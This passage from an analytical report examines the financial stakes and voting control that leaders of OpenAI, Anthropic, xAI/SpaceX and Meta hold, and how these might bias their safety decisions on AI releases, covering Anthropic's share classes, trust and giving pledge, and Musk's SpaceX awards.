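Musk lost the case on 18 May 2026. He had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). A nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late on both claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

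The trial therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders handled their conflicts well or enriched themselves improperly. The jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. The trial did produce testimony and documents. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers chose which documents to emphasize, but the figures for Altman's and Brockman's stakes came from financial disclosures and sworn answers. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but there appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December.

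On 8 May, while the trial was still going on, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about the Helion proposal and Brockman's ties to him. Comer asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and related documents going back to 2015, all by 22 May. The letter was not a subpoena, and its account of the deals came from press reports. Neither the committee nor OpenAI appears to have announced any outcome.

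On 12 May, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sells stock to the public. They did not open an investigation of their own. Their letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, which quotes it. They also argued that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI stock through pooled funds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declined to comment and has not publicly said whether it acted on the letter. A separate multistate investigation of OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) covered in June, concerns harm to users, not Altman's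 investments.

The attorneys general also complained that without direct equity in OpenAI, Altman has too little reason to care about its financial performance. They were writing on behalf of investors, who lose money if OpenAI overpays a supplier. More OpenAI stock might well make Altman negotiate harder with Helion, but it would also make a safety delay far more expensive for him. Selling his stakes in OpenAI's suppliers would be a better way to address both overpaying and rushing than adding a stake in OpenAI.

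## How much of Anthropic do its co-founders own, and what do their pledges to give it away change?

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.3% of the company. At the closing share price on 3 December 2026, each stake was worth roughly $28–29 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but the pledge isn't legally binding, and they would keep their majority of the shareholder votes even if they fulfilled it.

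Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is in nearly the opposite position to Sam Altman. Amodei's stake in Anthropic is about as large as Greg Brockman's in OpenAI, and he is one of the two people who decide, under Anthropic's policy, whether a risk assessment is adequate. The evidence is also much better than for OpenAI, because Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026 and so had to publish a prospectus listing what its directors and top executives own.

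### How the prospectus counts the shares

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the share counts below, which come from the prospectus's ownership table and show holdings on 30 September. The last two columns value those shares at the latest private funding round and at the price of the public offering.

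| Co-founder | Role | Shares (millions) | At $58.90 (May–June 2026) | At $83 (18 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $14.4 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability research lead | 242.9 | $14.3 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion |
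| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | $13.7 billion | $19.2 billion |

Nearly all of each total is stock the co-founder already holds, directly or through trusts. The rest is about 2.2 million options and about 640,000 restricted stock units due to vest by the end of November. Units that vest later aren't counted. The totals overstate what the options are worth, because the ownership table doesn't give the price a holder has to pay to exercise them. The error can't be large, since options make up less than 1% of each total.

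Anthropic lists Dario Amodei with 245 million shares, but 4.6 million of them are in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities. The donor permanently gives up the stock and then recommends which causes should receive the money. Amodei no longer owns those shares, although he still votes them under proxy agreements. Lichtenberg leaves them out, which is right for measuring what Amodei stands to gain, but a count of his votes should include them. Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse.

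Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and people often call him a co-founder. The company doesn't count him as one, and the table doesn't include his stake, so outsiders don't know how much he owns.

Founders don't usually have such equal stakes. Olah leads research on what happens inside AI models, which Anthropic uses to look for signs of danger, and he has slightly more stock than Amodei, the chief executive. If Amodei wanted to release a model and Olah objected on safety grounds, Olah would be arguing against his own financial interest as well as Amodei's. That would make his objection more credible, but with stakes this equal, none of the seven co-founders can give a financially disinterested opinion.

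### The November offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. The company sold 956.35 million new shares and the seven co-founders sold 23.65 million of their own, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. The co-founders' sales come to about 3.38 million shares per co-founder, or about $280 million each at the offering price, before tax and fees.

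Each of the seven co-founders sold only about 1.4% of their stake, so the sale barely reduced their conflict of interest. But it gave each of them more cash than most people could spend in a lifetime, so none of them now needs the share price to stay high to live very well.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, put each co-founder's holdings after the sale at 237 million to 241 million shares. That range fits six of the co-founders, but McCandlish started with fewer shares, and subtracting those in the sale leaves him with about 228 million.

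The value of these stakes has changed sharply in a short time. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. On 25 November they opened at $78, below the offering price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic rises 6.1% after-hours as AI sector rallies* (2026). By 3 December they had risen to a closing price of $121.04, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). Amodei had about 237.3 million shares left after the sale, so his stake grew by about $10.2 billion in those eight days, to $28.7 billion.

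The price apparently rose another 4.1% on 4 December, which would put it at about $126 and add roughly $1.2 billion to his stake. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026), the source for this, is weaker because it is a Chinese market commentary labelled as AI-generated.

Swings of this size make it harder to argue that a founder would notice the cost of one delayed model. A delay that took 5% off the price would have cost Amodei about $1.4 billion at the 3 December price, much less than his stake had gained over the previous week for reasons that had little to do with his decisions. However, he can influence a release date but not market sentiment.

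He also can't sell yet, because the co-founders agreed to a lockup that bars them from selling shares for up to 365 days from 18 November. It could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days, in May. They can't profit from a short-lived rise in the share price before then, so the lockup should make them care less about the price this winter and more about the price from mid-2027 onwards.

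### Who controls the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The table lists their terms from the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, has essentially the same terms.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
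| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own, called the Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on most matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic has only one Class F share, and its number of votes adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the total. If all the other shares together have 10 billion votes on a proposal, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share goes up to about 11.04 billion votes. So if the co-founders agree on how to use that share, they win any ordinary shareholder vote, even if every other investor opposes them.

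The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the co-founders, chooses most of the board through its Class T stock. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. If the board had nine seats, the trust would fill at least five, and the holders of the Class F share would choose the others. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's directors could remove Amodei even though he and his colleagues dominate the other votes.

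This arrangement looks good for safety because people with no shares choose most of the directors, but the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Many employees also have a lot of money in Anthropic stock, so if the trust's directors blocked a profitable release, both the co-founders and the employees would lose money from the delay. Employees could still side with the trust, and many of them joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, but they have a financial interest in the outcome that the trustees are meant not to have.

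The co-founders' control ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. To stay in the LLC, a co-founder has to keep at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the time of the offering. The trust's power has no end date, although amendments could change it.

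The co-founders can give away 80% of their stock without weakening their control. Sataua (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a co-founder could give away 98% and still help decide how the Class F share votes. If all seven did that, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the votes.

At an ordinary company, with no equivalent of the Class F share, the co-founders would lose most of their voting power by making the same gifts. Someone whose stock carried 10% of the votes would have 2% left after giving away four-fifths of it.

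The Class F share also weakens one motive for rushing, the fear that a long delay would dilute a founder's votes. The co-founders' 50.1% of the votes can't shrink, so impatient shareholders can't outvote them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a critical commentary, accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. But it objects that a small group's judgments on safety may shape Anthropic's AI for years, and that neither shareholders nor customers could do much about them.

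I.e., the protection only helps if the co-founders' judgment is good.

### The 80% pledge

NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reported that Dario Amodei published the pledge on 26 January 2026 in a 38-page essay on the risks of powerful AI. He wrote that all of the co-founders "have pledged" to donate 80% of their wealth, so they had presumably agreed on it earlier. Anthropic's prospectus repeats the 80% pledge but applies it only to each co-founder's "personal equity in Anthropic", which leaves out any other wealth they have.

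At the offering price, 80% of the seven co-founders' stakes was worth about $112 billion. At the 3 December price, 80% of the shares they still had was worth about $161 billion.

Nothing obliges the co-founders to keep their pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else.

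Amodei's 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds are the only gift by a co-founder that appears in the published share counts. They were worth about $557 million on 3 December. If he counts them towards his pledge, he has completed roughly 2% of it. A donor-advised fund has no annual payout requirement, so the money may not reach working charities for years, and the fund's name wouldn't show which causes it will support. He and the other co-founders may have made gifts that don't appear in the ownership table.

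Anthropic's own giving is separate from the co-founders' pledges and doesn't come out of their personal holdings. The company has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its fully diluted stock at the end of June, into a charitable vehicle called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It also matches stock that employees promise to charity, and it has committed $50 million to a fund for local nonprofits at the San Francisco Foundation. Early recipients of grants from that fund include a food bank and a homeless shelter.

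Amodei's published reasons for the pledge are mostly about inequality. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that people should worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", a remark that Fortune reported along with the pledge. He argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help with this problem. He also criticised people in the tech industry who dismiss philanthropy as useless or fraudulent, and credited the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, with helping to save tens of millions of lives.

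Amodei didn't present the pledge as a way to keep money out of safety decisions, so it would be unfair to call it a failure if it doesn't do that. But he did set a standard that the co-founders haven't met. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he praised Rockefeller and Carnegie for giving back to society, and wrote that people leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The pledge covers the wealth, but the Class F share, which Anthropic created ten months later, lets the co-founders keep much of the power after they have given the wealth away. The trust does limit that power, and Amodei might reasonably say that the trust's right to appoint most of the board is the larger part of the power.

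### What a fall in the share price would cost Amodei

The pledge matters for safety decisions because it changes who would lose money if the share price fell. The next table uses the 240.6 million shares listed for Amodei in the prospectus and a price of $85 per share, close to the stock's trading price on 20 November.

| | Whole stake | The 20% he would keep | The 80% he has pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
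| Shares | 240.6 million | 48.1 million | 192.5 million |
| Value at $85 | $20.45 billion | $4.09 billion | $16.36 billion |
| Loss if the price falls 10% | $2.05 billion | $0.41 billion | $1.64 billion |

So if he keeps the pledge in full, a 10% fall would cost him $409 million and the eventual recipients $1.64 billion. With the shares he has now and the 3 December price, the total loss would be $2.87 billion, including $574 million of his own.

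How much the pledge matters depends on how likely he is to keep it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he gives away the full 80% and a 10% chance that he gives nothing. On average he would then keep 28% of the stake, and his expected loss in the $85 example would be about $573 million. If the odds were even, he would keep 60% on average, and his expected loss would be $1.23 billion. These odds are invented, and he could also give away some amount in between.

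His reputation gives him a strong reason to pay. He has criticised other rich people for being cynical about philanthropy, so breaking his promise would be humiliating. He is most likely to break it if Anthropic does badly. If the shares lost 95% of their value, the 20% he hasn't pledged would be worth about $290 million, and people would probably forgive him for keeping more. Being free to revoke the pledge therefore works a little like insurance, because it reduces how much he would personally lose in a crash.

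### Less to gain, or a better reason to want it?

On the favourable view, the pledge acts like an 80% tax on Amodei's gains. When Anthropic's share price rises 10%, he makes $409 million instead of $2.05 billion, so he has less reason to talk himself into releasing a model. Even after the pledge, he would still be a multibillionaire with a larger personal stake than Altman, but an incentive one-fifth the size is surely better than the full one.

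But he may care just as much about the 80% he has pledged, because a person who believes in philanthropy still wants money that is going to charity. If he planned to give to charities that save one life for every $5,000, the $1.64 billion that a 10% fall takes from the pledged shares would be enough to save about 327,000 lives. Three more months of testing would then look very expensive, and he could want to skip them for the sake of the people the money would save. The pledge could also make him willing to take more risk, because charities could make much better use of extra billions than one rich man could.

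This worry is more than theoretical. Amodei's essay cites tens of millions of lives saved by philanthropy, so he presumably thinks his own donations will do a lot of good.

The Public Benefit Fund gives people who care about good causes another reason to want a high share price. Anthropic has said that its board may give the fund another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first such rise would come at $124.50. At that price, another 2% would be worth more than $40 billion. The shares closed just below that level on 3 December, at $121.04. Anthropic has yet to publish the details, and the board may also require the price to stay there for some time.

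But the charitable motive, followed honestly, leads to much more caution than the selfish one. A donor who wants to help strangers can't consistently ignore harm to them, while an owner who cares only about his own money can, unless it hurts the share price. If Amodei counts the 327,000 people whom his donations might save, he also has to count the people whom a dangerous model might kill. Even a small probability that a model would help someone start a pandemic would outweigh the donations.

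But people may not follow it honestly, because the good that the money would do is easy to picture, while the danger depends on a disputed reading of some test results. Someone who would be ashamed to release a model that might be unsafe in order to buy a yacht might feel no shame about doing it to buy malaria nets.

The pledge therefore probably helps against deliberate self-interest, because a person who really gives away 80% of their fortune is unlikely to endanger the public for the rest. It does less to prevent biased belief, and may even make the bias more respectable. It does nothing about the wish to keep control. A binding gift would be clearly better against deliberate self-interest, since the co-founders couldn't take the stock back. To reduce the bias too, they would need to put the money somewhere that doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. For example, a foundation could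 sell the donated shares soon after the lockup and hold a broad mix of investments.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and profit

Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that shareholders' returns are not its only goal. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also warns that its governance is "novel".

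"Balance" is a weak word, however. It allows the directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety but doesn't require them to put safety first. A board could use this language to defend either delaying a model for a year or releasing it on schedule.

Mowshowitz found the rest of the document disappointing. He thought Anthropic played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly. He suggested that it wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

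Anthropic might tone down talk of catastrophe in its prospectus because a prospectus is partly a sales document. But companies also have a legal reason to warn buyers about anything that could cost them a lot of money. If Anthropic's leaders expected to give up large profits for safety, their lawyers would want the prospectus to say so clearly. A mild warning is therefore some evidence that they don't expect to, though not strong evidence, because a general warning may be enough to protect the company.

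According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it won't slow AI development on its own, and that any limits on the pace would have to apply across the industry. He counted about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, against $131 billion in hand. These commitments, like OpenAI's bills, could put pressure on the company's leaders however much stock they have given away.

His most worrying observation is about the business plan, which he reads as depending on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Automated AI research is also one of the dangers for which Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold. Amodei helps decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate for models that can do such research, and the value of his shares depends heavily on the company building those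 models.

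## How much does Elon Musk stand to gain from xAI?

Elon Musk's stake in SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that absorbed xAI in February 2026, was worth about $669 billion on the morning of 7 December 2026. That is more than three times what Anthropic's seven co-founders had between them four days earlier. Going by the price SpaceX paid for xAI, the AI business accounts for about $134 billion of Musk's stake, but other methods give figures from $114 billion to well over $330 billion.

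### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and its main product is the chatbot Grok. As a private company, xAI never had to disclose his stake, so the figures below for the years before the stock offering are based on press estimates.

| Step | Price put on xAI | Who set the price | Musk's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding, 2023 | None | Nobody | Unpublished |
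| xAI takes over X, March 2025 | $80 billion | Two companies that Musk controlled | More than half of each company before, and of the merged company after |
| SpaceX takes over xAI, February 2026 | $250 billion | Two companies that Musk controlled | About half of xAI and 42% of SpaceX before, about 42% of the merged company after |
| SpaceX sells stock to the public, June 2026 | No separate price | Investors, who valued all of SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion | About 42% before, 40% after |

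Musk announced the sale of X, formerly Twitter, to xAI in a post on X. He valued the company at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt, or $45 billion with the debt included, just above the $44 billion he had paid for it in 2022. An earlier version of SpaceX's prospectus describes both mergers as deals between entities "under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

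The $250 billion price in the second merger has better support. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI a few weeks earlier. In the merger, it received SpaceX stock worth almost exactly $2 billion, based on the deal's $1 trillion valuation of SpaceX. So SpaceX paid about the same price per xAI share as Tesla had. Musk also runs Tesla, so it was hardly an independent buyer, but outside investors bought in the same funding round.

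If the merger overvalued xAI, Musk gained less than one might expect, because he owned so much of both companies. Suppose that xAI was worth only $150 billion, and that he owned 50% of it and 42% of SpaceX. xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the merged company, which would have been worth $1.15 trillion. Their share would have been worth $230 billion, a gain of $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. Musk would have gained $40 billion on his xAI stake and lost $33.6 billion on his SpaceX stake, for a net gain of $6.4 billion. SpaceX's other shareholders would have lost $46.4 billion.

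### What he owns now

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Musk sold none of his own shares. The offering put his fortune at about $1.1 trillion (Betz and Revell, *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, his fortune was back below $1 trillion (Compton, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*, 2026).

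The share counts in the next table come from SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the June version of its prospectus. The share price, $131.30, is from the morning of 7 December, as reported in a 24/7 Wall St. article about a hypothetical retired SpaceX investor (Tiarsmith, 2026).

| Holding | Shares | Value at $131.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares he owns outright, mostly through trusts | 4.77 billion | $626 billion |
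| Options to buy shares at $8.40 | 350 million | $43 billion, after paying the $8.40 |
| Award that depends on a Mars colony | 1 billion | $131 billion, if it paid out |
| Award that depends on data centres in space | 302 million | $40 billion, if it paid out |

Press estimates of his share of SpaceX range from 42% to 48%, mostly because they differ on whether to count the awards. *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported 48.4% in August, along with Musk's fair objection that the figure included shares he hadn't yet earned. The 45% reported in December in *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also seems to include them. Without the awards, Musk owned about 40% of the company after the offering.

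A 5% fall in SpaceX's share price would cost Musk about $34 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for Dario Amodei if Anthropic's shares fell by as much. However, a late release of Grok probably wouldn't lower SpaceX's value by 5%, because the company also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. If the delay lowered the value of only the AI business by 5%, and that business was worth a fifth of SpaceX, Musk would lose about $6.7 billion.

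Musk's share of the votes is much larger than his economic interest. Most of his shares are Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share, while the public's Class A stock carries one. After the offering he had 82.4% of the votes, including those from the shares in the two awards, which he can already vote even though he may never earn them. Without those shares he would have about 78%, still enough to control the company.

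### Awards that pay only at very high valuations

SpaceX's board granted Musk the billion-share award in January 2026. It is split into 15 equal parts, each with a target for the company's market value. The targets rise from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion. SpaceX was worth about $1.79 trillion at the close on 4 December (Berkowitz, 2026), which is above the first three targets. But Musk receives none of the shares until Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. Fortune (2026) estimated that the full award could be worth $600 billion or more.

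xAI granted the smaller award in November 2025. It originally depended on valuation alone, and Musk had earned the first 25.2 million shares by the time of the merger. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the award, took those shares back and gave him 302 million Class B shares on harder terms. They vest in 12 steps as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, but only once the company has also built data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. For comparison, the long-term goal of Terafab, a chip-making project described in the same prospectus, is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year.

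Musk gave up shares that would have been worth $3.3 billion in December and got more votes in return. The change also weakened his incentive to hurry. Under the old terms, a run of successful Grok releases might have lifted SpaceX past the next target and paid him within months. His payment now depends on data centres that are many years away at best.

In November 2025, Tesla gave Musk a third award of 423.7 million shares in 12 equal parts, worth up to 12% of its voting shares over ten years. To earn each part, he has to meet a market-value target, between $2 trillion and $8.5 trillion, and an operating goal, such as delivering a million robots. Meridian (2025), a pay consultancy, noted that over 75% of the shares voted were in favour, although the two main firms that advise shareholders on voting had recommended rejecting the award. One of them, Glass Lewis (2025), called it "excessively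 dilutive". At Tesla, unlike at SpaceX, Musk has signed away his votes on the shares he hasn't earned.

An award of this kind rewards different choices than stock a person already owns does. For example, a leader might own 10% of a company worth $1.8 trillion and be due to receive another 1% if it reaches $2 trillion. She can keep to a steady plan that leaves the company at $1.8 trillion, or rush out a product that has an even chance of taking it to $2.1 trillion or down to $1.4 trillion. Rushing is bad for shareholders because the company would be worth $1.75 trillion on average, and it would cost her an average of $5 billion on the stock she owns. But it also gives her a 50% chance of an award worth $21 billion, which adds $10.5 billion on average and leaves her $5.5 billion better off on average than under the steady plan.

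Studies of executive pay have tried to measure this effect, which is strongest when a target is close. On 7 December Tesla's shares fell by about 12%, leaving the company worth about $1.43 trillion, roughly 29% below the award's first target. The extra conditions on the SpaceX awards are so far from being met that the awards can hardly influence a decision about the next version of Grok. For now, Musk's ordinary SpaceX stock gives him a much stronger financial interest in that decision.

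### Tesla's investment and his Tesla shares

Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, worth about $2.5 billion on 7 December. xAI also bought $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla between the start of 2024 and April 2026, including $269 million of large batteries in one month. These sums are small for companies of this size, so it would have little effect on Tesla if xAI stopped growing.

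Musk's stake in Tesla is worth much more than Tesla's stake in xAI. A trust of his held 413 million Tesla shares at the end of 2025, according to FinancialReports' *Tesla, Inc. Director's Dealing 2025* (2025), a copy of a regulatory filing. He also has 304 million options, according to The People's Pharmacy's *How Much Tesla Does Elon Own*. This is an unusual source for share counts, but it cites a filing from April 2026, and its total of 20.3% is consistent with other reports that he controls about a fifth of Tesla. At the price on the morning of 7 December, the shares and options together were worth roughly $265 billion.

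### How much of his fortune depends on xAI?

Musk's SpaceX and Tesla holdings came to about $934 billion that morning. There are several ways to estimate how much of his $669 billion SpaceX stake depends on AI.

| Method | AI's share of SpaceX | Part of Musk's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 17% | $114 billion |
| Merger prices, February 2026 | 20% | $134 billion |
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | 33% | $219 billion |
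| SpaceX's statement that most of its value would come from AI | Over 50% | Over $330 billion |

The 2025 figure comes from Tunguz, an investor who analysed the prospectus. The 2026 figure comes from Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), which attributed $2.56 billion of the $7.81 billion in revenue to AI. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported what SpaceX had told investors about AI's value.

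None of these methods is very good. Revenue ignores costs, and the AI business lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, while the Starlink satellite internet service made an operating profit of $1.7 billion. A valuation based on current profits would be negative for xAI. The merger price is the last price put on xAI alone, but it is ten months old and predates a huge contract with Anthropic. SpaceX made its statement while trying to sell stock to investors who were excited about AI.

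Musk probably stands to gain between $134 billion and $335 billion from xAI, or about 14% to 36% of the value of his holdings in the two companies. Even the low end is more than four times the value of Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI.

It is hard to be more exact because SpaceX has mixed the businesses together. Its AI division includes Grok, X and computer rentals. The division spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, about four times its revenue, so it needs money from the rest of SpaceX or from investors. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees xAI's largest equipment leases. SpaceX also plans to launch AI data centres into orbit from as early as 2028. If that works, it will be even harder to divide the profit between rockets and AI.

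The merger also gave Musk more to lose if Grok caused a disaster. While xAI was separate, a disaster could have destroyed it without reducing the value of his SpaceX shares. Now the resulting lawsuits and cancelled government contracts could hurt Starlink and the rocket business too. He therefore has more reason to be careful than he did in 2025.

### Renting computers to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres where xAI trains its models. It will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to the passage of the prospectus that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

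At the full rate, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, nearly five times what the whole AI division earned in 2025. If the contract runs to the end, the 35 months at the full rate will bring in about $44 billion. But because of the cancellation clause, SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion of that at any time.

One unnamed customer, which The Next Web took to be Anthropic, provided about $1.5 billion, or 19.5%, of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue. If that is right, almost 60% of the AI division's revenue came from a competitor, and the rest of the division, including Grok and X, brought in about $1 billion. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*, Anthropic would be the company least likely to rent SpaceX's servers if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage. On this view, the valuable part of xAI is its data centres.

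The contract makes it cheaper for Musk to delay Grok for safety reasons, but it makes an industry-wide slowdown more expensive for him. If xAI paused training to investigate a worrying test result, it could rent out the idle computers and would still collect Anthropic's payments. An industry-wide slowdown, such as one required by law, would hold back xAI and also reduce Anthropic's need for computers, and Anthropic could cancel the contract within three months.

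The contract also gives him some power over Anthropic, because he could threaten to end it on 90 days' notice and Anthropic would struggle to replace so much capacity in that time. The threat is less believable because he would lose $15 billion a year by carrying it out.

### Why he wants control

Musk has explained his wish for control mainly in connection with Tesla. In January 2024 he wrote that he would be uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. He said this would give him influence but still let other shareholders overrule him. In October 2025 he told investors he didn't want to build a "robot army" and then have shareholders throw him out.

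One can read this as a safety argument, since somebody will control these machines and Musk trusts himself more than he trusts whoever might replace him. But the argument he made for Tesla doesn't justify what he has at SpaceX, where the other shareholders can't overrule him. Only a vote of the Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chair, and he holds 91.6% of that stock. Fortune (2026) reported that critics wrote to the company before the offering, pointing out that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed. SpaceX has no equivalent of the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's board.

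### What critics say about the deals

Critics complain that Musk uses his stronger companies to rescue his weaker ones. X had heavy debts when xAI took it over. xAI was spending far more than it earned when SpaceX took it over, and the combined business lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). When SpaceX and Tesla discussed a merger in the autumn, the research firm New Constructs called it "the only way to bail out Tesla shareholders", according to Tiarsmith's *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"* (2026).

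The bailout story is partly right, since X's investors and lenders surely benefited when X joined a company that people wanted to invest in. But by December, both the investors who swapped xAI shares for SpaceX shares in February and SpaceX's earlier shareholders had a paper gain of about 25% from the merger price. The Anthropic contract suggests that SpaceX got something valuable for its $250 billion.

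The dealings with Antonio Gracias are harder to defend. Gracias, a SpaceX director, runs the investment firm Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts. These will cost xAI about $20.2 billion over their lifetimes, of which it paid $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. Part of the money from the stock offering was also due to repay debt held by Valor, X and xAI's investors. Fortune (2026) calculated that after these and other commitments were paid, less than $18 billion would be left for building AI capacity.

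Gracias, a director who might be expected to question Musk, sits on the committee that will help set Musk's pay. But he earns money when xAI uses more computers, and funds connected to Valor hold about $66 billion of SpaceX stock. He would therefore have two financial reasons to dislike a long pause in training: the rent on those computers and SpaceX's share price.

Musk does step aside from some decisions. He stayed out of the merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla because, he said, he was "a conflicted party". Special committees of the two boards ended the talks on 7 December after failing to agree on a price, although Musk had called the merger a good idea. This is decent evidence that directors can act independently of him when the law and Tesla's other shareholders require it. But releasing Grok requires no such committee. According to its prospectus, SpaceX has two permanent board committees,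 one for audits and one for pay and nominations, and management, which Musk leads, is mainly responsible for assessing risks.

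## How is Mark Zuckerberg's fortune tied to Meta's AI decisions?

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta, a stake worth roughly $207 billion at the share price on 5 November 2026. He has about 61% of the votes, so like Elon Musk at SpaceX, he can outvote all other shareholders combined. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and a single AI model probably matters much less to his fortune than investors' opinion of Meta's overall AI spending.

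### His shares, votes and pay

As a listed company, Meta must publish its leaders' holdings every year. Its *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 341,823,978 Class B shares for Zuckerberg as of 1 April. He also votes 639,347 Class A shares that belong to the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research organisation he funds, but he has no financial interest in them.

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one. In April, Meta had about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, and Zuckerberg held nearly all of the Class B. His stock was 13.5% of all shares but carried 60.8% of the votes, enough to elect the whole board. By October, those percentages had slipped to 13.4% and 60.6%. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when he sells it, so he can't pass the extra votes to a buyer.

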